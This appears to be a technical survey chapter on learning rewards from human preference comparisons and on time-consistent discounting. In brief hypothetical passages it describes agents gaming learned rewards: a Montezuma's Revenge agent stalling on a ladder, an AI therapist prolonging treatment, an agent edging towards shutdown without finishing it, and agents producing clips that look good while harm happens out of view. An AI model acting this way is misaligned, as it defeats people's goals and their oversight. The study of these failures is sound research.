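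4. Any other pair (r, V) that expresses ≽ₛ must have r = αr̃ + β, for some positive α and some constant β. Since r̃ is r∗ minus a constant, r is also a rescaled and shifted version of r∗. Neither change affects a ranking of infinite runs, so r expresses ≽.

The person's beliefs enter this argument only through the constant r̄ and the function Ṽ. A false belief can distort Ṽ in any way, but it can only shift the reward by the same amount everywhere. In the corridor, someone who knows about the wall and someone who thinks the corridor wraps round both imagine the robot ending up at the treasure for good. For both, the average r̄ is 0, and the relative rewards are −1 per step in cells 0 to 3 and 0 in cell 4. A third person imagines that the robot will always drift back to the wall and stay there, so r̄ is −1, and the relative rewards are 0 in cells 0 to 3 and 1 in cell 4. For all three people,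 the treasure is worth 1 more per step than any other cell.

The pessimist's case has a practical problem that is easy to miss. If the engineer's simulator ends each run at the treasure, the robot never receives the reward of 1 in cell 4, so every route scores 0 and reaching the treasure sooner earns nothing extra. Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless only if all runs have the same length.

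Bootstrapped return can fail to represent someone's preferences if the process they imagine can settle into different long-run patterns. Suppose someone believes that a robot in cell 0 gets stuck there forever, while a robot anywhere else eventually finds the treasure. The average reward is −1 from cell 0 and 0 from the other cells, so there is no single r̄ to subtract. This person would rather watch the robot pace between cells 2 and 3 for any number of steps than see it in cell 0. They also prefer less pacing to more, so each step of pacing must lower the return. No finite value for cell 0 is low enough to fit all of these preferences.

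This restriction seems more serious than it first appears, since people often think that some accidents are permanent. The proof would still work under the weaker assumption that the average reward is the same from every starting state. For example, if a delivery van ends up permanently either in its garage or in a ditch, the proof would work if both states gave zero reward from then on, but not if the ditch kept costing money.

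### Long clips in place of lotteries

Step 4 of the proof needs its own argument, because a ranking usually determines only an order. If we fix one end state, V cancels, and comparisons of one-step clips that finish there rank all state-action pairs by reward. Any two reward functions that express ≽ₛ must therefore have the same best and worst pairs, and we can rescale both so that the best pair gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

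Now suppose they disagree about some pair in between, with one function giving it 0.6 and the other 0.7. Take a clip that repeats this pair 100 times, and another clip of 100 steps in which the best pair fills 65 steps and the worst fills the rest. The repeated pair adds up to 60 or 70, depending on the function, and the mixture adds up to 65 under both. The functions rank the two clips in opposite orders, so they can't both be right about the person. (Marklund and Van Roy draw the steps of the mixture at random and appeal to the law of large numbers, but the idea is the same.)

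Decision theorists normally measure how much better one outcome is than another by offering gambles. Here a long clip replaces the gamble, and proportions of time replace probabilities. Distinguishing a reward of 0.60 from one of 0.61 requires a mixture in which the best pair fills between 60 and 61 per cent of the steps. The shortest clip that allows this has 23 steps, 14 of them the best pair, and finer distinctions generally need longer clips.

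The logit model removes the need for long clips. If two one-step clips end in the same state, the share of people who choose one of them determines the difference in reward. But this depends entirely on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when they care more.

### Testing the other assumptions

The alignment axiom excludes some people whom the theorem ought to cover, including anyone who judges clips by partial return. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with two states and a single action. A step from state 1 gives a reward of 1 and a step from state 2 gives −1. The person ignores the future, so V is zero in both states. A clip that consists only of being in state 1 scores 0, and a clip in which the agent goes from state 1 to state 2 scores 1, so the person prefers the second clip. But going to state 2 is the worst possible outcome of that step. In any imagined future, being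 in state 1 with the next step still open must be at least as good as having already gone to state 2, so no π and P can account for the preference.

They fix this by adding a fictitious third state and a fictitious second action. The person imagines the agent taking this action as soon as the clip ends and moving to the new state, where the reward is zero forever. The axiom then holds on the enlarged problem, and a corollary of the theorem shows that the conclusion also holds for the original states and actions.

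The same device can accommodate any V, if the fictitious exit from state s has a reward of V(s). This makes the theorem more general, but it also shows that the axiom has little to do with belief. The remaining claim is that people add up the rewards of their actual goal within the clip and then add a number that depends only on the last state.

That claim can fail if people learn from the clips. If a viewer thinks the corridor wraps round and then sees the robot push left from cell 0 without moving, they learn that it doesn't wrap and will judge the next clip differently. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain about the environment and update their beliefs as they watch. The claim can also fail if the imagined policy varies between clips. Assmus and colleagues assume that people expect the agent in the clip to carry on as it has been doing. Under that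 assumption, if a data set mixes clips of clumsy and skilful agents, the same end state has several values, and no single V fits.

Another difficulty is that the theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones. The clip that repeats one pair 100 times might show a robot stepping right from cell 2 and ending up back in cell 2 each time, before it jumps to cell 4. The theorem applies only if people score such a clip by its contents rather than reject it as impossible.

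*RENEW* (2026), which presents a method for correcting an agent's learned simulator with human comparisons, gives the example of a simulator that wrongly lets a maze-solving agent pass through walls. Someone asked which clip better serves the goal may prefer the one with the teleporting agent, because the agent arrives sooner, while someone asked which clip is physically plausible would reject it. *RENEW* treats the preference for teleporting as a problem because it can reinforce the simulator's mistake, but that preference is the right answer for the Alignment Theorem. The example is hypothetical, and real raters may well mix the two questions unless the instructions separate them.

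Restricting the data to possible clips can also leave the reward ambiguous. If both clips always start in the same cell and show only possible moves, a reward of −1 per step with the correct values explains the choices no better than a reward equal to the advantage with V set to zero. The theorem can rule out the second explanation only because it also assumes comparisons between clips that start in different states or break the rules of the environment.

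### Two simulated people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid. A robot's goal is to reach the top right corner and stay there, with a reward of 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Two simulated people share this goal, and both think the robot makes progress with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stays put. One knows that the walls are solid, but the other believes that a robot leaving the grid on one side comes back on the opposite side. The other corners look very close to the goal to this second person, so their relative values are high.

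Each clip was a random walk of length 3 from a random cell, moving only between neighbouring cells. The simulated people answered according to the logit model with bootstrapped return, and the learner fitted a reward and a value for every cell. To make the task harder, the researchers removed all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a root mean squared error of 0.1, measured after rescaling the learned reward to the range 0 to 1.

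That is a lot of answers for 50 unknown numbers. Knox and colleagues' delivery experiment collected fewer than 2,000 usable preferences. The remaining error is not small either. A reward function of zero everywhere would have an error of 0.2 on this grid, because only one cell in 25 differs from zero. The simulation measured only the error in the reward, not the behaviour of a robot trained on it. A rough reward may well be enough for good behaviour in such a small grid.

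Learning slowed markedly when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. With larger values, choices depend mostly on where the clips end and carry less information about the rewards inside them. Making all clips end in the same cell sped learning up again, especially when the values were large. So although the theorem makes shared endings unnecessary, they remain useful when data are scarce.

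The simulation confirms that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions hold. It doesn't test whether real people satisfy those assumptions, since both simulated people followed the assumed rule exactly.

### When people and learner follow different rules

A designer rarely knows which rule people follow and may guess wrong. Marklund and Van Roy worked through the combinations of assumed and actual rules for a learner with unlimited data. In the table, "yes" means that the learner recovers a reward that ranks policies as the person would, and "no" means that it may not.

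| People follow | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

When people follow partial return, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return simply finds that V is zero. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage can fail, and the counterexample needs only two states, *good* and *bad*. The agent can stay where it is or move to the other state:

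| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Stay | −ε |
| Good | Move | 0 |
| Bad | Stay | −1 |
| Bad | Move | −1 |

For small ε, the best policy is to stay in the good state and receive a reward of −ε per step. People who compare one-step clips by partial return slightly prefer moving out of the good state, because the move gives a reward of 0. A learner that treats this preference as a judgement about long-run quality ranks moving above staying. Its agent always leaves the good state and loses at least half a unit of reward per step on average. With ε = 0.01, this large loss results from a preference so slight that people choose the move only 50.25 per cent of the time.

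The row for cumulative advantage with correct beliefs is more encouraging. The learner may mistake the advantages for rewards, but this does no harm in the environment where people made their judgements, because any policy's expected return and expected sum of advantages differ by an amount that depends only on the starting state. In the corridor, the robot that always goes right from cell 1 has a return of −3 and advantages that add up to 0. The coin-tossing robot has a return of −18 and advantages that add up to −15. Both sums are 3 higher than the returns, so the ranking of the robots doesn't change. The ranking might change in a different environment, and a directly learned policy has the same drawback.

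False beliefs break this result under all three learning rules. Someone who thinks the corridor wraps round regards left as the best move from cells 0 and 1, so going left from either cell has an advantage of 0, while going right from cell 1 has an advantage of −1. If the learner uses these advantages as rewards in the real corridor, a robot starting in cell 1 goes left and then pushes against the wall for ever, getting a reward of 0 at each step. Assuming bootstrapped return doesn't help, because a reward equal to the mistaken advantages, together with V = 0, fits the choices perfectly.

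The last row matters most in practice because most systems assume partial return. If people also consider where clips end, no reward function can match their choice probabilities under partial return unless V is zero, and what the learner infers depends on which pairs it sees. Suppose two actions in the same state have rewards of 0 and 0.5. The data often show the worse action leading to a state that people value at 1, and the better action leading to one they value at −1. The scores are 1 and −0.5, so people choose the clip with the worse action 82 per cent of the time. With enough pairs like this, the learner ranks the actions the wrong way round, even if people's values are correct.

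Bootstrapped return does best in the comparison, since it fails only when people judge decisions by false beliefs. Whether that exception matters depends on how real people choose. The delivery experiments could not settle this, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave bootstrapped return to future work. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding another number for a clip's starting state, which would cover people who judge by the change in expected return. The extra number would not help the learner with the wraparound believer above, who gives the top score to pushing left at the wall whatever the clip shows happening next.

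### Advantages mistaken for rewards

Partial return describes people's choices poorly, yet systems built on it often work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people's preferences follow cumulative advantage and the learner assumes partial return, the function it learns as a reward is an estimate of the advantage.

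With perfect estimates, the set of optimal policies stays the same. In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest possible total is therefore zero, and an agent achieves it only by taking a best action every time. Because the immediate reward already identifies the best actions, the discount factor doesn't affect which actions are best, and the agent doesn't need to plan.

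This kind of reward can also speed up training. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, in 100 small random grid worlds, and it learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward. The conditions were favourable, since the advantages were estimated from 100,000 noiseless comparisons.

Real estimates contain errors, some of which can affect when the agent finishes. Comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step, so the learner in the corridor might end up with estimates that are 1.5 too high. A step right then appears to earn 1.5 and a step left to cost 0.5, so an agent that maximizes the sum of these estimates gains 1 from each trip back and forth and never has a reason to pick up the treasure. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate in each cell still goes straight to the treasure.

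In general, the outcome depends on *loops*, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that maximises the total reward without discounting will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, it will always finish, even if it would do better to carry on. Knox and colleagues checked this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, comparing an agent that treated the estimates as rewards with one that picked the highest estimate at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

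One remedy is to let clips continue after the task ends, with the agent remaining in a final state where it receives no reward. The learner can use comparisons that include these steps to work out where zero is. In Knox and colleagues' tests, this moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. They warn against treating partial return as a safe assumption, because learning still often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

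They also apply the idea to language models. Developers commonly learn a score from comparisons of single replies, then train the model as if each reply were a complete task, even when the model will hold long conversations. If the score is interpreted as a reward, it ignores everything that happens after the reply. An advantage already includes the later consequences, so under that interpretation it is right to choose the reply with the highest score. The code is the same either way, but the second interpretation assumes that raters can judge how a reply affects the rest of a conversation, which is a strong assumption.

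### Means mistaken for ends

An advantage measures whether an action was good. A reward learner may instead learn the *value* of a state, and this error can do much more damage. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) call a state an instrumental goal if people want the agent to reach it mainly because of what it leads to, and a terminal goal if they want it for its own sake.

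Their main example has three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, and an attempt to move from there to the *instrumental goal* succeeds with a small probability ε. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always tries to move on and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), while staying at the instrumental goal forever averages −1, the worst possible result.

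In one of the paper's illustrations, M = 20 and ε = 1/15. A full cycle lasts 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state. If we set the relative value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal is valuable because the agent waits so long for a chance to reach it.

Now suppose the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and this value, with weight β on the value. Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of *conflation*. Their formulas give these averages per step:

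| Reward that the agent maximises | Keep cycling | Stay at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward (β = 0) | 1.12 | −1 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.2 | 1.31 | 2.55 |
| Value alone (β = 1) | 2.10 | 16.76 |

At β = 0.1 the agent still does what the person wants, but at about 0.13 it switches abruptly to the worst policy. In more extreme environments the switch comes at a smaller β, such as about 0.002 when M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive lower bound on β, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. The problem fails the stability condition in such an environment, because a tiny error in the reward causes the greatest possible loss.

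The same paper shows how ordinary reward learning produces this error. In its setup, rewards depend only on the state, and people use bootstrapped return to compare one-step clips that start in the same state. The learner scores each clip by adding the rewards of its two states. People choose according to the difference in value between the end states, but because the starting state's reward cancels, the learner attributes that difference to the end states' rewards. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain of pairs, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this leads to the worst policy once M exceeds about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

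Values are dangerous as rewards, while advantages are harmless, because a value rewards the agent for being in a promising state and rewards it again for every further step there. An advantage gives no such repeated reward. In the example above, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −2.12 each time, because the agent incurs the penalty of 1 and forgoes the average reward of 1.12 that it could be getting.

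According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when it has both states with high reward that the agent can't visit often and states with high value but low reward that it can visit any number of times. The corridor has no states of the first kind. A robot that treats value as reward there still goes to cell 4, since that cell has the highest value and the robot can remain in it.

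In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. Marklund and colleagues recount an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which an agent trained on a learned reward stopped at the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose learned reward favours short periods of resisting a compulsion. A cured patient leaves, so the system might get more reward by prompting short periods of resistance for ever than by working towards a cure. In another hypothetical, people want to shut down an agent whose learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutdown. The agent may keep taking such steps without ever completing the last one.

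So far, the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The ladder shows that something similar can happen in practice, but it doesn't show how often.

### States that the learner gets wrong

Learning V separately from r removes the source of this confusion if people follow bootstrapped return. A different problem remains, because the person and the learner must describe what happened in the clip in the same way. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that a person may track the situation with their own states, which they update by their own rule after each observation. For example, a driver may care whether the car has already been warned about a cyclist, while the learner's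 state records only positions and speeds. The learner then must infer both the person's states and the rewards attached to them.

People may also see less than the agent does. An agent might then learn to produce clips that look good while something undesirable happens out of view. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this case.

Errors in the learner's estimate of what happened affect the learned reward differently from a person's false beliefs about the future. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that can't observe the state and estimates it using an imperfect model of the environment. People choose between real runs, but the learner represents those runs with its own estimates, which adds an explicit error term to the learned reward on top of the usual error from limited data. A separate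 V can't absorb that term, because the mistake is about what happened within the clip, not what the person expected to happen afterwards.

More data alone may therefore not be enough. Van Roy also doubts that people can supply enough data in complex environments, where the clips may have to be long. He suggests that AI systems could compare the clips and give a short reason for each choice, so a person only has to agree or disagree. He also recommends that agents keep learning about the reward while they act, and ask before doing anything risky when they are unsure what the person wants.

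## Whether preferences held now and later agree

So far we have assumed that a person has a single ranking of futures. But people compare clips before they live with the robot, and their ranking may change in between. A robot that keeps following the old ranking may do things the person no longer wants, but if it switches whenever the ranking changes, it may never finish what it starts.

Let ≽₀ be a person's ranking at the start of a run and ≽ₕ their ranking after history h. Suppose two plans differ only in what the robot does after h, when the first follows policy π and the second follows π′. The person is *dynamically consistent* if, for every h that has positive probability, they prefer the first plan under ≽₀ exactly when they prefer π to π′ under ≽ₕ.

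People can violate the condition in two different ways. Their ranking may change over time, usually because they give extra weight to whatever is about to happen. Or they may keep the same ranking of lotteries but still want one thing before a risk resolves and another afterwards.

### Stationarity and memory

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it if everything turns out as expected. His answer depended on why people give future pleasures different weights. Someone might care about drinking champagne next 26 September because of how far off the date is, or because it is their birthday. A weight based on distance can change as the date approaches, which may lead the person to revise the plan.

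Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties of choices between dated payments. The last is dynamic consistency for payments without risk.

| Property | The ranking of two payments stays the same when … |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | both payments move by the same delay, and the person judges them on the same day as before |
| Time invariance | both payments and the day of judgement move by the same amount |
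| Time consistency | only the day of judgement moves |

Any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. For example, under time invariance, a preference between two payments stays the same if we move both the payments and the day we compare them by a week. Under stationarity, it also stays the same if we then move just the payments back. Only the day of comparison has changed, so the two properties together give time consistency.

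In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) included stationarity among his postulates about the utility of an infinite programme of consumption, and derived impatience from them for broad classes of programmes. Stationarity concerns a ranking held on one day, so it doesn't by itself imply that the person will still agree with that ranking a week later. Agreement doesn't require stationarity either. Someone who enjoys champagne only on their birthday isn't stationary, since moving the bottle to another day spoils it, but they never disagree with their earlier self. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives a similar example about wine on day 10, and concludes that stationarity has no intuitive appeal of its own.

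Dynamically consistent preferences can also depend on the past. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a consumer who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. After eating pizza on Monday, this person wants pasta on Tuesday. Tuesday's preference depends on Monday's meal, but the person could have predicted it and planned for it on Monday morning.

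Peitler (2023), in *Axiomatizing Preferences over Varying Time Horizons*, assumes that a person has a finite life and maximizes expected utility, and that their preferences are dynamically consistent and ignore both the past and any final outcome that the options share. If the order of outcomes matters to them at all, they must add up a value for each period and discount at a constant rate. Weakening only the consistency axiom allows *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which applies one extra discount to everything after the present. Someone who discounts this way changes their mind only when a consequence is imminent.

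Halevy measured all three properties in 176 students. They chose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, first with the earlier payment due immediately and then with it due in four or five weeks. When those weeks had passed, they faced the second choice again. At least half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of these were also stationary. About half of the inconsistent students were stationary. At those proportions, a test of stationarity would misjudge the consistency of roughly one student in three. Comparisons of clips collected in a single sitting also can't show whether people stand by their answers, because that requires repeating the question later.

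### Reversals caused by discounting

In Strotz's model, a person at date τ weights the pleasure of date t by λ(t − τ), which depends only on how far away t is. He proved that λ(t) must equal kᵗ, for some constant k, if the person is always to confirm their earlier plans. In that case 1958 counts k times as much as 1957, whether the person is deciding in 1956 or in 1957. With any other λ, the relative weight of two dates can change as they come closer.

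Adding together two goals that each have constant discounting can produce a goal that doesn't. Suppose a household robot serves Alice and Bob and gives their goals equal weight. Both enjoy the same rewards, but Alice discounts them by a factor of 0.9 per step and Bob by a factor of 0.5.

| Date of the reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Bob's weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
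| Joint weight | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 |

The robot can obtain 1 unit at date 0 or 1.3 units at date 1. The early reward is worth 2 and the later one 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82, so the robot takes the early one. Now suppose it will face the same choice between dates 2 and 3. Judged from date 0, the early reward is worth 1.06 and the later one 1.3 × 0.854 = 1.11, so the robot plans to wait. But if it starts afresh with equal weights when date 2 arrives, the values are again 2 and 1.82, and it takes the early reward.

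Neither Alice nor Bob has changed their mind. Alice always prefers to wait, since 1.3 × 0.9 is more than 1, and Bob never does, since 1.3 × 0.5 is less. At date 0, Bob cares much less about date 2 than Alice does, so her preference decides. Once date 2 arrives, he cares about it as much as she does, so the joint choice reverses. This reversal occurs whenever the later reward is between about 1.11 and 1.43 times the earlier one, if the choice is far enough ahead.

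### Why the joint goal needs a memory

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how much an agent can lose through such reversals. An agent receives 0.5 for each step of play, discounted by 0.5 per step, and 0.3 for each step of work, discounted by 0.9 per step. Working forever is worth 3. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, the most of any plan, so the agent plays and plans to start work at the next step. At the next step it makes the same calculation and plays again. It therefore plays forever, which was worth only 1 when judged from the first step.

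A cleverer way of combining the two goals would not help if the joint goal ignored the past. Pitis proves this from three main conditions:

- Each person's preferences, and the joint preferences, satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the joint ranking. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.
- All the rankings are dynamically consistent.

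The rule for combining preferences must also work for any preferences that meet these conditions, and each person's preferences must make a difference.

Given the first two conditions, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the joint value is a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant. If the joint ranking ignores history, the same weights apply at every date. Suppose Bob is indifferent between two ways of continuing from tomorrow, but Alice is not. The difference in joint value then comes entirely from Alice, so it is 0.9 times as large today as it will be tomorrow. If instead only Alice is indifferent, the difference today is 0.5 times what it will be tomorrow.

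Dynamic consistency requires today's and tomorrow's joint values to rank all lotteries over continuations the same way. Two expected utility functions with the same ranking can differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so dynamic consistency allows just one factor. The conditions contradict each other because no single factor equals both 0.9 and 0.5.

Pitis resolves the contradiction by letting the weights depend on history. After every step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, so at date 2 Alice's weight is 0.81 and Bob's is 0.25. The early unit is then worth 1.06 and the later reward is worth 1.3 × (0.81 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1.11, so the robot waits as planned. It has to remember only one extra number per person. Alice and Bob each have an ordinary Markov reward, but the reward for their joint goal depends on the past unless the state includes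 these weights. A designer who pools answers from people with different time preferences, and gives the reward model only the original state, could therefore miss the joint goal even with perfect data.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, similarly conclude that a group ranking without a dictator can't be stationary, but can be time consistent if it isn't time invariant. Carrying the weights forward gives up time invariance in this way, because the robot's weights at date 2 differ from its weights at date 0. Millner and Heal also argue that earlier work treated time consistency as time invariance and stationarity combined. Pitis likewise describes Koopmans's stationarity as a form of dynamic consistency, which is justified only if preferences are time invariant.

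A drawback of this repair is that by date 10 Alice's weight is about 357 times Bob's, even though Bob will care as much about date 10 when it arrives as he once cared about date 0. Pitis acknowledges that a dynamically consistent agent always acts on the preferences it had at the start, and proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*. At each step, the agent moves the weights partway back towards fresh ones. A parameter η sets how much of the past it keeps, from η = 0 for starting afresh every time to η = 1 for full commitment.

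Pitis tested this on a version of the work and play example in which the agent gradually comes to prefer an occasional break to constant play. Full commitment was worth 3.2 when judged from the first step, and starting afresh was worth 2.635. With η = 0.9, the agent played once, worked for 14 steps and then took a break every ten steps, which was worth 3.105. Allowing a little inconsistency thus gave later preferences some influence while only slightly reducing the value judged from the first step.

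### Discounting that never causes a reversal

Lattimore and Hutter found exactly which systems of discounting are time consistent. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

One direction is immediate, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The other direction uses a choice between one reward at time t₁ and another at t₂, with sizes that make the agent indifferent at time 1. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at time k, so the two weights must have the same ratio at time k as at time 1. Repeating this for other pairs of dates fixes all the ratios.

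When the weights depend just on how far ahead a date is, only geometric discounting satisfies the condition, as Strotz found. Any sequence satisfies it if each weight stays attached to a fixed date. The joint weights 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854 are not geometric, but they cause no reversal if the robot keeps using the last two at date 2. If it restarts the sequence at that date, it uses 2 and 1.4 instead, and their different ratio can reverse its preferences. Marklund and Van Roy's criterion for infinite runs avoids the issue because all dates count equally in the limit. The condition is still used in the theory of general-purpose agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, extends its results to time-consistent discounts that shrink faster than geometric ones.

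Violating the condition can leave an agent with nothing. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that looks only at the current step and the next always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the prize. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step collects it at step 3. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so their horizon moves in the same way. But Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, because few games have such a reward structure.

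Small deviations do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between the weights used at two times by adding up the absolute differences over all the dates that still lie ahead. Judged from time 1, the agent's loss from its later changes of plan is at most

D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T)

where D is this distance and T is a time after which the remaining rewards are negligible. Rounding errors in the discount therefore do little damage, which is the kind of stability a well-posed problem needs. But Lattimore and Hutter also construct cases in which the loss almost reaches the bound, so small changes at every step can add up over a long run.

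### An agent that foresees its reversals

Strotz describes two strategies for a person who knows that they would otherwise abandon a plan. The first is *precommitment*, which means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. At date 0, the robot serving Alice and Bob values the planned wait at 0.05 more than the early unit that it expects to take at date 2, so it would give up as much as 0.025 units of immediate reward to bind itself. Strotz thinks that people bind themselves less often than this reasoning suggests because they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. A designer who is unsure what people want has the same reason to be cautious about precommitment.

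The second strategy is *consistent planning*, in which the agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time as a separate player in a game and work backwards. In one of their examples, the agent weights the first three rewards by 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 now, for a weighted total of 8, or continue. If it continues, it gets 1 now and then chooses between 3 at the second step, for a total of 5, and 1 at the second step followed by 3 at the third, for a total of 9. But at the second step the agent will weight the remaining rewards by 3 and 1, and will choose the immediate 3. Continuing would therefore yield 5 rather than 9, so the agent should take the 4 now.

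The result is a *subgame-perfect* policy, from which no player gains by deviating alone at any point. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy always exists in their setting, where there are finitely many actions and observations, and rewards eventually stop mattering. There can be more than one. With the growing prize, the agent that looks two steps ahead has two, one that would collect at any odd-numbered step and one that would collect at any even-numbered step.

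The gap can be much larger for Pitis's procrastinator. Playing forever is subgame-perfect, since a single day of work gains nothing if play resumes tomorrow. Working forever can also be subgame-perfect, if one day of play would lead all later selves to play forever. Playing forever is worth 1 to each day's agent, and working forever is worth 3. So foresight alone doesn't determine what the agent will do, and Lattimore and Hutter take this lack of uniqueness as a further reason to use time-consistent discounts.

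### Reversals caused by risk

In the examples so far, everyone maximised an expected sum, and only the weights changed. The other kind of reversal can occur without discounting. The French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that many people answer in a way that expected utility can't represent. In the version below, the person draws one of 100 tickets, and prizes are in millions of dollars.

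| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky, first choice | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Safe, second choice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky, second choice | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer the safe option in the first choice, where it guarantees a million, and the risky option in the second, where they will probably win nothing either way. This violates independence, because the two choices differ only in the prize for tickets 1 to 89, and within each choice that prize is the same for both options.

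Suppose the draw has two stages, and the person first learns whether the ticket is among the first 89. If it isn't, they may reconsider and choose between a million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of five million. These options are the same in both choices, so a person who considers only what can still happen must make the same decision in both. But they planned to play safe in one and take the risk in the other, so they will break one of the plans.

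### From dynamic consistency to independence

The example generalises into an argument for independence. Peter Hammond developed it in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), and Edi Karni and David Schmeidler analysed its premises in *Atemporal Dynamic Consistency and Expected Utility Theory* (1991). In the notation used here, it has three:

1. Dynamic consistency: the person prefers a plan now exactly when they will prefer its continuation later.
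2. Judging only what can still happen: a preference at a later point depends on the prospects remaining there, and not on what might have happened instead. Philosophers often call this *consequentialism*, in a narrower sense than in ethics.
3. Reduction of compound lotteries: only the overall probability of each outcome matters, and not the number or timing of the stages that produce it.

Let ℓ, ℓ′ and m be any lotteries. With probability α the person gets to choose between ℓ and ℓ′, and otherwise they get m. By reduction, planning to choose ℓ amounts to the single lottery αℓ + (1 − α)m, and planning to choose ℓ′ amounts to αℓ′ + (1 − α)m. By dynamic consistency, the person prefers the first mixture to the second exactly when they will prefer ℓ to ℓ′ at the point of choice. By the second premise, this later preference is the one they would have if they faced only that choice. So they prefer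 the first mixture to the second exactly when they prefer ℓ to ℓ′, which is independence.

Each direction of "exactly when" yields a different half of the conclusion. Weak independence needs only the inference from later to earlier: if ℓ will be at least as good when the time comes, then planning on ℓ is at least as good now. The person who prefers a short route to a long one, but is indifferent when both carry the same chance of disaster, has no objection to the long route at the outset but will object if the disaster doesn't happen. They violate full dynamic consistency but lose nothing by planning to take the short route, which is at least as good for them at both times. This matters for whether an optimal policy exists, which is not guaranteed for every total preorder.

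### Which premise to give up

Anyone who finds the usual answers to Allais's choices reasonable has to reject one of the premises. Mark Machina, in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), rejects the second premise. He argues that people who violate independence may care about risks they have already borne, and that requiring them to ignore those risks partway through assumes what the argument is meant to prove. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another because his mother has just said she prefers tossing to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance. Her preference after the toss takes the toss into account, so she is dynamically consistent.

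This defence seems right about the mother, but it makes a learner's task harder. Two environments can produce the same history even though the person faced very different risks in them. A clip of Abigail receiving the treat doesn't show whether Benjamin had a chance of getting it. Pitis raises a related worry about taking preferences over trajectories as basic, because people often consider what else could have happened when they judge a trajectory.

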